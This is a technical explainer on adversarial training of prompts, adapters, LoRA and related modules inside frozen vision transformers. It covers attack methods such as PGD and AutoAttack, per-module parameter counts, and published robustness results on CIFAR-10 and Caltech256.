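# Adversarial training of prompts, adapters and LoRA modules inside frozen vision transformers

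## The problem and the basic method

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into square patches and processing them as a sequence. After standard training, it labels ordinary photographs very well but fails almost completely when an attacker makes small, well-chosen changes to the pixels. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which attacks the network during training and trains it to label the attacked images correctly. This normally means updating every weight.

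A variant that needs fewer resources keeps the pretrained network, or backbone, frozen and trains only small parts inserted into it. These may be prompts (extra trainable tokens that pass through the network alongside the image), bottleneck adapters (small two-layer networks inside each block) or LoRA modules (low-rank adaptation, which adds a trainable low-rank matrix to a frozen weight matrix). The main question is how much this reduces robustness, if at all, compared with training the whole network.

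### One image through a ViT-B

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer. Researchers usually test methods for frozen backbones on its base size, ViT-B.

Take a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and patches of 16 × 16. That makes 196 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The patch embedding, a single matrix $E$, turns each flattened patch into a vector of width $D = 768$, and these vectors are the tokens. In front of them the network places a class token, a learned vector that belongs to no patch. It then adds a learned position vector to every token, since otherwise nothing would mark where in the image a patch lay. So 197 tokens enter the first block:

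$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\, x_p^1E;\, \dots;\, x_p^{196}E] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

Twelve blocks follow, all with the same structure:

$$z'_\ell = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

LN is layer normalisation, which brings each token to a common mean and spread and then applies a learned scale and offset. MSA is multi-head self-attention. Three weight matrices compute a query, a key and a value from every token, and the match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the other's value is added to the first token's output. Twelve heads do this in parallel, and a fourth matrix mixes their outputs. Patches exchange information only in this step. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each token separately, widening it from 768 to 3,072 numbers, applying a nonlinearity and narrowing it again.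 The terms added at the end of each formula are skip connections, so each half of a block adds a correction to its input.

After the twelfth block, the network keeps only the class token, normalises it and passes it to the classification head, which produces one score per class. For a new task, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replace this head with a single linear layer initialised to zero.

The blocks hold about 85 million of the model's 86 million weights. Each block has about 7.1 million, in four attention matrices of 768 × 768 and two MLP matrices of 768 × 3,072. The patch embedding has about 0.6 million, and a ten-class head has fewer than 8,000. The formulas work for any number of tokens, so one can add prompts without changing any weights.

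Many robustness experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 images in ten classes, each only 32 × 32 pixels. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) shrinks the patches to 4 × 4 pixels for these images, which gives 64 patches of 48 numbers each. The transformer blocks can stay as they are, but a patch embedding built for 768 inputs can't take patches of 48 numbers.

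### Adversarial examples and how to find them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a network can misclassify an image after a hardly perceptible change, which they found by maximising the network's error. The same change could fool a second network trained on different data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

The formal definition needs a limit on the change. Let $x$ be an image that the model classifies correctly as $c$, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $g_k(z)$ be the model's score for class $k$ on an image $z$. Then $z$ is an adversarial example if

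$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad \|z - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d$$

Under the middle condition, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Digital images usually store each colour value in 8 bits, so the smallest step is 1/255, and the usual budget of $\epsilon = 8/255$ allows up to eight steps in either direction.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes can fool a classifier. If an attacker shifts each of $n$ inputs by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, the output changes by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit per pixel stays fixed. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so at $\epsilon = 8/255$ the output moves by about 4,700 times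 the average weight. The direction of the shifts matters far more than their size, because random shifts of the same size mostly cancel. With weights of roughly equal size, random shifts would typically move the output by about 12 times the average weight.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, using the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the image:

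$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y$ for the true label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the idea in smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ clips every pixel back into the allowed range around the original image. PGD-7 takes seven such steps and PGD-20 takes twenty, usually from a random starting point within the budget. Both methods are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients through it.

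In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different points but with very similar loss values. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

That was too optimistic about PGD as people actually run it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced its failures to the fixed step size and to cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant doesn't change its decisions, but it can make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to step in.

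Their answer, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with settings fixed in advance:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss. APGD is a PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls.
- APGD aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss built from ratios of score differences, so that rescaling the scores has no effect.
- FAB, also aimed at particular classes, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary.
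- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and spends up to 5,000 queries per image.

AutoAttack counts an image as robustly classified only if all four of its attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the gap was more than ten points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test.

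Every model therefore has two accuracy figures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack at a specified epsilon. Robust accuracy is always an upper bound on the model's true robustness at that epsilon, because a better attack can lower it.

After ordinary training, a ViT's accuracy under attack is close to zero. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and van Dijk, 2021) found 0% accuracy under two strong attacks and below 6% under PGD, no better than convolutional networks. *FullLoRA* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured a ViT-B with 98.65% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.00% under both PGD-20 and AutoAttack at 8/255. On ImageNet, the standard collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the model's accuracy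 fell from 85.79% to 0.00%.

### Training against the attack

Goodfellow and colleagues first made adversarial training practical by averaging the loss on clean images with the loss on FGSM images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this cut one network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But FGSM examples are a narrow set, and Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger epsilons, networks trained on them overfit to them and had no robustness to PGD.

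They proposed to train against the worst change within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed images. Each training step runs PGD on a batch against the current weights, computes the loss on the perturbed images, and updates the weights to reduce that loss.

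This last step needs justification because the perturbation itself depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues appealed to Danskin's theorem, which under certain conditions lets one treat the worst perturbation as fixed when computing the gradient. Their networks did not meet the conditions, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the case for the method rests on the empirical finding that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

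Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training and lowers accuracy on clean images. With PGD-7, each update needs seven forward and backward passes through the network to build the attack and an eighth to learn from it, where ordinary training needs one. A wide convolutional network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 scored 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it scored 87.3% on clean images but reached 45.8% under PGD-20.

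### The same problem with a frozen backbone

Now split the parameters. Let $\theta$ be the frozen backbone and $\phi$ everything that may change, meaning the inserted modules and usually the new classification head. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, write the objective in this form, here with slightly different symbols:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta, y;\, \theta \cup \phi)\Big]$$

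The minimization is now over $\phi$ alone, but the maximization still involves the whole network. The training attack therefore has to follow gradients through both the backbone and the modules, back to the pixels. An attack computed on the backbone alone would solve a different maximization problem. Hua and colleagues use PGD-7 with steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, and they update only $\phi$ after each attack. Full adversarial fine-tuning is the special case in which $\phi$ contains every weight.

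The plainest reason to freeze the backbone and train only a small module is to save storage. Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024), in *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*, give the example of a hundred tasks, which would need a hundred fully fine-tuned copies of the backbone. At four bytes per weight, a ViT-B takes about 344 megabytes, so a hundred copies take about 34 gigabytes. The LoRA variant of Yuan and colleagues trains 4.85 million weights, or about 19 megabytes, so one shared backbone and a hundred LoRA modules take roughly 2.3 gigabytes. Training also uses less memory, because the optimiser keeps running values only for the weights that change.

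Freezing weights does not shorten the attack steps, because each one still runs through the entire backbone. Eskandar and colleagues state that prompt tuning saves no time in training or in use. Yuan and colleagues measured a drop in training time on CIFAR-10 from 11.2 hours to 8.4, but this is modest given that they trained only about a twentieth of the weights.

### What ordinary fine-tuning would lead one to expect

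Outside the adversarial setting, small modules often do better than full fine-tuning. Liu, Zhu and Huang (2025), in *Collaborative Low-Rank Adaptation for Pre-Trained Vision Transformers*, list results for a ViT-B on VTAB-1K, a benchmark of 19 classification tasks with only 1,000 training images each:

| What is trained | Trainable weights (millions) | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 85.8 | 65.6 |
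| Classification head only | 0.04 | 52.9 |
| Prompts | 0.60 | 69.4 |
| LoRA | 0.33 | 72.3 |

LoRA outperforms full fine-tuning on 15 of the 19 tasks. Much of its lead comes from the eight that test geometric understanding, such as counting objects or judging distance, where it averages 59.8% and full fine-tuning averages 47.6%. Liu and colleagues attribute full fine-tuning's lower accuracy to overfitting, because 1,000 images are too few to train 86 million weights.

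The gap may be smaller than reported. Liu and colleagues took baseline figures from earlier papers where they could, and the same row of full fine-tuning results already appears in *Aggregate, Decompose, and Fine-Tune* (2023). The baseline is therefore an old number, and a carefully tuned rerun might score higher. Newer work supports the direction of the gap. In *A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models* (2026), LoRA beat full fine-tuning on five of six vision models, and the rank of its matrices made little difference. The ViT reached 76.70% at rank 1 and 77.02% at rank 16.

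There are good reasons to doubt that any of this carries over to robustness. The overfitting explanation depends on tiny training sets, and CIFAR-10 supplies 50,000 training images. A more basic difference is in what the modules have to do. In ordinary fine-tuning they redirect features that already work. Under attack, the features of an ordinary backbone are themselves the weak point. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes the conflict between clean and robust accuracy to features that predict the label well but break under small perturbations. A frozen backbone goes on computing those features, and a small module has to counteract them from wherever it sits. (A backbone pretrained on adversarial examples would start from a better place.)

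Mądry and colleagues also found that robust classification takes a larger network than clean classification does, and that small networks trained against PGD could end up predicting the same class for every input. Their finding is about the size of the whole network rather than the number of trainable weights, so it doesn't establish whether a large frozen model with a small trainable part would have the same problem. Still, the finding makes it risky to assume that a third of a million trainable weights will be enough.

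Published papers also disagree about whether LoRA can match the robustness of full adversarial fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues report comparable robustness for their LoRA variant. Wang and colleagues report a persistent gap across LoRA-based methods and suspect that the low-rank constraint rules out some of the weight changes that robustness needs.

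## The modules and what each can change

Whether a small module can make up for a backbone's fragile features depends partly on which steps of the computation it can change. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) showed in language models that prompts, adapters and LoRA all amount to a correction $\Delta h$ to a vector $h$ that the frozen network already computes. The methods differ in which vector they correct and what corrections they can produce.

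The counts below are for a ViT-B, which has 12 blocks and tokens of width 768. Training a ten-class head adds 7,690 parameters (10 × 768 weights and 10 biases) to any of these counts.

### Shallow prompts

Jia, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Prompt Tuning*, brought prompts from language models to the ViT. In their shallow version, $p$ trainable vectors, stacked in a matrix $P$, join the image tokens at the first block:

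$$[x_1, Z_1, E_1] = L_1([x_0, P, E_0])$$

$$[x_i, Z_i, E_i] = L_i([x_{i-1}, Z_{i-1}, E_{i-1}]), \qquad i = 2, \dots, 12$$

$L_i$ is the $i$-th frozen block, $x$ the class token, $E$ the patch tokens and $Z$ whatever the prompts have turned into on their way through the blocks. $P$ is the same for every image. The prompts enter after the network has added the position vectors, so it makes no difference where in the sequence they stand. (In language models it can matter. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) put the trainable vectors in the middle of a text instead of at its start and got slightly worse results, probably because the words before them could not draw on them.)

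Ninety-six prompt tokens of width 768 contain 73,728 trainable numbers. The ten-class head brings the total to 81,418, which is the 81K that Eskandar and colleagues list for their experiments with 96 tokens. Despite having few weights, the prompts add a lot of computation, because adding 96 tokens to the usual 197 gives every block about 49% more tokens to process, including at every step of the training attack.

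The term "visual prompt" can also mean a pattern added to an image's pixels. *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models* (2022) trains a single pattern $v_\phi$ for all images, so the frozen network receives $x + v_\phi$. In theory, this seems a weak defense because the attacker's range of allowed changes moves with the image. The pattern can help only if it shifts images to places where the frozen network is more stable.

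Prompt tokens have more influence than that, because every patch can attend to them from the first block on. But Eskandar and colleagues suspect that shallow prompts are too weak for robustness. In their view, the prompts change only the inputs to the feature extractor, which remains the same non-robust function.

This is literally true, but the prompts still change the function the network computes from the image, because they affect what every patch token becomes. Deep prompts don't change any of the backbone's weights either. The argument is better read as a guess about how much influence the prompts have.

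Theory doesn't settle how much a prompt can change a frozen vision transformer. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that there is a transformer which, given the right prompt, can approximate any sequence-to-sequence function whose output doesn't change too fast. But a backbone already trained for another purpose may not be such a transformer. The paper also shows that, for a given single transformer layer, there are datasets the layer cannot memorise with a prompt of any length. This limit may not hold for a ViT-B, which has twelve layers.

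### Deep prompts and key-value prompts

Jia and colleagues' deep version trains a separate set of prompts for each block:

$$[x_i, \_, E_i] = L_i([x_{i-1}, P_{i-1}, E_{i-1}]), \qquad i = 1, \dots, 12$$

The blank marks the outputs at the prompt positions, which the network discards before inserting the next set of prompts. With 50 prompts per block, this adds 12 × 50 × 768 = 460,800 parameters, about 0.5% of the model, compared with 38,400 for 50 shallow prompts. Hua and colleagues use ten prompts per block, or 92,160 parameters.

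Using fresh prompts at each block matters under attack because a deep prompt enters block 9 with the same value whether the image is clean or perturbed. A shallow prompt has already been through attention with the patches in eight blocks, and a perturbation can alter it in each of them.

Within one block, a deep prompt can affect the image tokens only through attention, where it supplies a key and a value. The network discards the outputs from the prompt's query and its pass through the MLP. Prefix tuning, another method from language models, therefore skips these steps and appends trainable vectors $P_K$ and $P_V$ directly to the keys and values. *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* (2024) notes that this keeps the output sequence at its original length, whereas ordinary prompt tokens lengthen it. Eskandar and colleagues use this key-value form for their deep prompts. They count 768 parameters per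 token, so eight tokens in each of twelve blocks use 73,728 parameters, the same as 96 tokens at the input. A design with an independent key and value for every token would need twice as many.

He and colleagues worked out what the extra keys and values do to one attention head. Let $q$ be the query of some token, $k_j$ the original keys and $h$ the head's original output. Leaving out a constant that scales the scores, the new output is

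$$h' = (1-\lambda)\,h + \lambda\,\text{softmax}(qP_K^\top)\,P_V, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot p_i)}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot p_i) + \sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j)}$$

where $p_i$ are the trained keys, the rows of $P_K$. The head's original output shrinks by a factor of $1-\lambda$, and a mixture of trained values fills the gap. If a query matches all keys equally well, ten prompts next to 197 tokens take 10/207 of the attention, or about 5%, and fifty take about 20%. Training can raise these shares by finding keys that match better. The share $\lambda$ also depends on the query, so an attacker can influence it even though the trained keys and values are out of reach.

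The formula also implies that prompts in a block can't change the ratio between that block's attention weights for two patches, because the ratio is $\exp(q \cdot k_1) : \exp(q \cdot k_2)$, which doesn't include the prompts. If an attack makes the class token attend three times as much to a misleading patch as to an informative one, prompts in that block can reduce both weights, but the ratio stays at three to one.

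How serious this limit is depends on how the prefix affects later blocks. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes a claim by Petrov and colleagues (2023) that prefixes can only add a bias to the attention output. In its experiments on language models, prefixes changed the attention pattern substantially, and longer prefixes changed it more. The two positions are compatible because the ratios stay fixed only within a block and for given inputs. The prefix changes the block's outputs, which are the next block's inputs, so the next block computes different queries and keys.

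The number of prompts also limits how they can correct a head's output. Each of the twelve heads in a ViT-B works with vectors of width 64. With ten prompts, the correction is a mixture of the same ten value vectors for every image. He et al. point out that a head needs at least as many prompts as its width, here 64, before the correction can point in every possible direction.

Hua and colleagues observe that even prompts initialized to zero change the network's output, because of the softmax. A key of zeros has a score of 0 with every query, which still adds exp(0) = 1 to the denominator.

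### Bottleneck adapters

Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, introduced the bottleneck adapter for transformers. It narrows a token to $m$ numbers, applies a nonlinear function $f$, widens the result again and adds it to the token:

$$h \leftarrow h + f(hW_{\text{down}})\,W_{\text{up}}$$

Houlsby and colleagues put two adapters in each block, one after attention and one after the MLP. Hua and colleagues keep only the one after the MLP, which reduces the token width $d$ by a factor of eight, to $m = 96$. With biases, each adapter has $2md + d + m$ parameters, or 148,320 per block, for a total of 1.78 million.

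An adapter works on each token separately, so it can't change which patches exchange information in its own block. It also receives the features only after the preceding frozen layers have processed the perturbation. Unlike a linear correction, an adapter is nonlinear, so in principle it can leave ordinary features almost unchanged and act only when some combination of them passes a threshold. This is a plausible way to suppress a perturbation, although the adapter's output can vary in only 96 of 768 directions.

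The formula for prefixes from He and colleagues has nearly the same form as this one, with the softmax in place of $f$ and the number of prefix vectors in place of the width $m$. The main differences are the factor $\lambda$ and where the correction is applied.

Unlike prompts, adapters can start close to the identity function. Houlsby and colleagues initialised adapter weights near zero and found that training may fail if adapters start too far from the identity. *AdapterTune* (2026), designed for frozen vision transformers, wraps its adapters around the whole block and starts with a correction of exactly zero. When adapters start with no effect, the first attacks in adversarial training target the original backbone with its new head.

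Adapters remain in the network after training and must run in sequence with the frozen layers. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) measured the resulting delay on GPT-2 medium, a language model. For a single input of 128 tokens, two adapter designs raised the running time from 19.8 milliseconds to 23.9 and 25.8. On large batches, with smaller adapters, the increase was only 2 to 3%.

### LoRA

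LoRA leaves the sequence of operations as it is and changes the matrices. For a frozen matrix $W$ with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, Hu and colleagues compute

$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

$A$ has size $r \times d_{\text{in}}$, $B$ has size $d_{\text{out}} \times r$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The change to $W$ therefore has rank at most $r$. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so the module has no effect at first.

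Only one of LoRA's two matrices can start at zero. Each matrix's gradient contains the other as a factor, so if both are zero, neither ever changes. Hua and colleagues describe zeroing both in one of their set-ups, which taken literally would leave LoRA with no effect. But their CIFAR-10 results with that set-up are far better than those from training the head alone, so their code presumably does something slightly different.

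Within a block, LoRA can change how strongly a token attends to one patch relative to another, which prompts can't do. The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $(W_Qx_i) \cdot (W_Kx_j)$, so changing either matrix changes the ratios between attention weights. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, usually the query and value matrices, and Hua and colleagues did the same with $r = 16$. Yuan and colleagues also adapted the key matrix and both MLP layers, with $r = 32$.

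Each adapted matrix costs $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ parameters. For the rank-32 version, one block needs:

- 3 × 32 × (768 + 768) = 147,456 for query, key and value
- 2 × 32 × (768 + 3,072) = 245,760 for the two MLP layers

That makes 393,216 parameters per block and 4,718,592 across twelve blocks, which matches the 4.72 million that Yuan and colleagues report. Their total cannot include a trained head, which would bring the rounded figure to 4.73 million. Hua and colleagues' smaller version has 49,152 parameters per block and 0.59 million in all.

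After training, one can compute $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ once and store it in place of $W$. The merged model is an ordinary ViT that runs at the original speed. It gives the same outputs as the unmerged model, so it is equally robust. But each merged copy is as large as the backbone, so storing one per task no longer saves storage. One can instead keep a single backbone and, when switching tasks, subtract the old task's product $BA$ and add the new one's. Left unmerged, rank-32 LoRA adds about 5.6% more multiplications per token. This is far less extra computation than 96 shallow prompts require, although LoRA has 64 times as many weights as the prompts.

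The merged model is an ordinary ViT, so full adversarial fine-tuning could in principle reach the same weights. LoRA can reach the weights found by full fine-tuning only if its rank is high enough. Hu and colleagues note that when LoRA is applied to every matrix and the biases are also trained, it can make roughly the same changes as full fine-tuning as $r$ grows to the full rank. Larger adapters or longer prefixes don't approach full fine-tuning in this way. For ordinary tasks, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can be enough, even in a very large language model. Robustness may need a higher rank, and Yuan and colleagues chose 32 as a compromise between size and accuracy.

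### Bias-only and normalisation-only tuning

Two other methods insert nothing and train only a few of the network's existing parameters. One of them is bias-only tuning. Most layers compute $Wx + b$, and bias-only tuning trains the vectors $b$ and the offsets of the normalisation layers, which total about 0.10 million parameters in a ViT-B.

A bias shifts every token by the same amount, whatever the image. Changing the key bias has no effect, because it adds the same number to all of a query's scores and the softmax cancels it. A query bias does matter, since it changes some keys' scores more than others. In ordinary fine-tuning, training only the biases can be nearly as accurate as training the whole model. On five fine-grained classification tasks, such as telling bird species apart, Jia and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 88.4% for bias-only tuning and 88.5% for full fine-tuning.

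Normalisation-only tuning trains the scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$ in

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta$$

where $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's 768 numbers and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A ViT-B has two such layers per block and one at the end. Twenty-five layers with 1,536 parameters each make 38,400. Houlsby and colleagues found this too little for good performance on language tasks, and under attack it does badly as well. Yuan and colleagues trained only the normalisation layers adversarially on CIFAR-10 and got 21.0% under AutoAttack, against 48.3% for full adversarial fine-tuning.

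A module with few parameters can still make a high-rank change. Changing the normalisation scales has the same effect as multiplying each column of the matrix $W$ that follows by its own factor. If training halved all the scales, the equivalent change to $W$ would be $-W/2$, which has the same rank as $W$. A rank-32 LoRA module can't reproduce this, despite having far more parameters.

### LNLoRA

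This mismatch is roughly the problem that Yuan and colleagues set out to fix. They trained a ViT-B on CIFAR-10 in the standard way and adversarially, five times each, and compared the average absolute size of each type of parameter in each of the twelve blocks. The scales and offsets of the normalisation layers differed most. They concluded that LoRA, which leaves these layers frozen, would struggle to approximate an adversarially trained model, and they put a trainable normalisation in front of the low-rank matrices:

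$$h = Wx + BA \cdot \text{LN}(x)$$

FullLoRA adds a module called LNLoRA to the attention and MLP layers, the patch embedding and the classification head. In 2026, Wang and colleagues used both LoRA and LNLoRA as baselines for their sparse method.

LNLoRA is based on a suggestive but crude comparison of the average absolute size of weights. Two attention matrices can have the same average and compute entirely different things, so the comparison could easily miss the changes that matter most for robustness. Training only the normalisation layers also gave a poor result, which indicates that most of the necessary change is elsewhere in the model.

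The formula doesn't fully provide the fix either. The frozen normalisation still feeds $Wx$, and the new branch still passes through a bottleneck of width $r$, so it can't undo a change in all 768 scales any more than LoRA can. Most of the added layer is redundant in principle, because $A$ could absorb its scale and its subtraction of the mean, and its offset only adds a constant vector to $h$. The exception is the division by $\sigma(x)$, which differs from token to token. In the attention matrices and the first MLP layer, $x$ has just come out of a frozen normalisation, so the division probably changes little. It may matter more in the second MLP layer, where the inputs have not just been normalised.

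Yuan and colleagues also measured how far the tuned weights lie from those of a fully fine-tuned model, and found that FullLoRA came closer than LoRA. But to make the comparison, they folded the new normalisation parameters into the backbone's own normalisation layers, which produced a different network from the one they trained. LNLoRA may still train better in practice, since a redundant parameter can make optimisation easier. In their ablation, the added normalisation raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.7 points.

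Unlike LoRA, LNLoRA can't be merged into $W$. LoRA can be merged because $BAx$ is a fixed matrix times $x$, but LNLoRA divides by $\sigma(x)$, so each token would need its own matrix. Yuan and colleagues consider the extra computation negligible, and at this rank it is only a few per cent, but a user who wants an unmodified ViT after training can't use LNLoRA.

FullLoRA has 4.85 million parameters at rank 32. The modules on the patch embedding and the head account for about 0.05 million of the increase over LoRA, and the normalisations for about 0.08 million. A low-rank module on the head saves no parameters. The head's matrix is 768 × 10, so its rank can't exceed ten, and a rank-32 pair for it has 24,896 parameters, more than three times as many as the matrix itself.

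The table lists the configurations worked out above. The sizes leave out a separately trained head.

| Module | Where it acts | Trainable parameters in a ViT-B | Merges into the frozen weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow prompts, 96 tokens | Input of the first block | 0.07 million | No |
| Deep prompts, 10 per block | Input of every block | 0.09 million | No |
| Key-value prompts, 8 per block | Keys and values in every block | 0.07 million | No |
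| Bottleneck adapter, width 96 | After the MLP in every block | 1.78 million | No |
| LoRA, rank 16 | Query and value matrices | 0.59 million | Yes |
| LoRA, rank 32 | Query, key, value and both MLP matrices | 4.72 million | Yes |
| LNLoRA, rank 32 (FullLoRA) | The same matrices, patch embedding and head | 4.85 million | No |
| Bias-only | Existing biases and normalisation offsets | 0.10 million | Nothing to merge |
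| Normalisation-only | Existing scales and offsets | 0.04 million | Nothing to merge |

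## Choosing the pretrained backbone and starting the classification head

A small module adjusts what a frozen backbone computes, so the choice of backbone matters as much as the choice of module. A backbone is called robust if it was pretrained adversarially and standard if it was trained in the ordinary way. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* that nearly all widely used public models are standard, because adversarial pretraining takes a lot of compute.

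### Six methods from two kinds of backbone

Hua and colleagues made the most direct comparison of standard and robust backbones. They used ViT-B and Swin-B, a transformer of similar size that computes attention within local windows. Both versions of each model were trained on ImageNet, but the robust version was trained against PGD-3 attacks at 4/255, half the budget of the later attacks.

They trained each backbone in six ways: all weights, adapters, LoRA, biases only, deep prompts, or the classification head alone (linear probing). They initialized the head randomly each time. They trained with PGD-7 at an epsilon of 8/255 and measured the robust accuracies below with PGD-10 at the same epsilon. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and Caltech256, which has 257 classes of everyday objects and, in their split, only 57 training images per class.

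Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy, in per cent:

| Backbone and method | Standard, CIFAR-10 | Standard, Caltech256 | Robust, CIFAR-10 | Robust, Caltech256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, all weights | 87.91 / 50.45 | 52.82 / 25.91 | 89.32 / 51.62 | 71.01 / 36.68 |
| ViT-B, adapters | 64.19 / 29.13 | 46.24 / 10.94 | 88.17 / 52.63 | 78.11 / 46.51 |
| ViT-B, LoRA | 82.42 / 47.68 | 1.01 / 1.07 | 90.03 / 56.28 | 75.22 / 45.16 |
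| ViT-B, biases | 56.30 / 31.19 | 41.07 / 16.07 | 88.29 / 52.94 | 77.09 / 47.19 |
| ViT-B, deep prompts | 68.61 / 31.40 | 36.94 / 9.89 | 88.64 / 54.25 | 75.54 / 46.79 |
| ViT-B, head only | 52.99 / 0.21 | 53.80 / 0.50 | 84.42 / 35.81 | 79.35 / 48.22 |
| Swin-B, all weights | 87.54 / 51.79 | 62.71 / 34.77 | 93.02 / 59.12 | 77.35 / 49.13 |
| Swin-B, adapters | 70.32 / 32.83 | 41.48 / 10.27 | 90.23 / 55.70 | 80.24 / 52.73 |
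| Swin-B, LoRA | 80.55 / 47.67 | 0.29 / 0.28 | 90.02 / 56.88 | 77.02 / 50.25 |
| Swin-B, biases | 62.25 / 35.02 | 1.44 / 1.44 | 90.25 / 56.94 | 79.50 / 52.43 |
| Swin-B, deep prompts | 66.90 / 35.12 | 45.22 / 18.36 | 90.24 / 57.38 | 79.74 / 53.07 |
| Swin-B, head only | 42.13 / 1.62 | 25.92 / 0.60 | 84.16 / 37.30 | 81.79 / 54.47 |

Starting from a standard backbone, full fine-tuning had the highest robust accuracy in all four comparisons. None of the parameter-efficient methods reached 20% on Caltech256. LoRA came within about three to four points of full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, far ahead of the other small modules, but scored about 1% or less on Caltech256, even on clean images. That looks more like failed training than a limit of the module, because training only the ViT-B's head gave 53.80% clean accuracy on the same dataset. Wang and colleagues also started from standard ImageNet backbones,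 but they used sparse updates instead of LoRA and came close to or exceeded full fine-tuning.

A larger pretraining dataset did not substitute for adversarial pretraining. Hua and colleagues repeated the ViT-B runs with a CLIP backbone, pretrained to match images with their captions on about two billion pairs. On Caltech256, its best robust accuracy was 6.60%, with adapters, and full fine-tuning reached only 5.29%. LoRA scored 4.86% on both clean and attacked images, as would happen if the network predicted one common class for every image. On CIFAR-10, CLIP did worse than the ordinary ImageNet model with every method except bias tuning, where it was about one percentage point better.

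Robust backbones helped the small modules most. On Caltech256, switching from a standard to a robust ViT-B raised adapters' accuracy under attack from 10.94% to 46.51%. Full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 gained barely a point from the same switch, presumably because 50,000 images and 86 million trainable weights were enough to replace the standard backbone's fragile features.

For the ViT-B, the order of the methods also reversed. Robust accuracy averaged over the two datasets was 50.72% for LoRA, 50.52% for deep prompts, 50.07% for biases, 49.57% for adapters and 44.15% for full fine-tuning. Linear probing averaged only 42.02%, though it was the best method on Caltech256. The order reversed less for the Swin-B, where full fine-tuning averaged 54.13%, within about a point of every small module, and was the best method on CIFAR-10.

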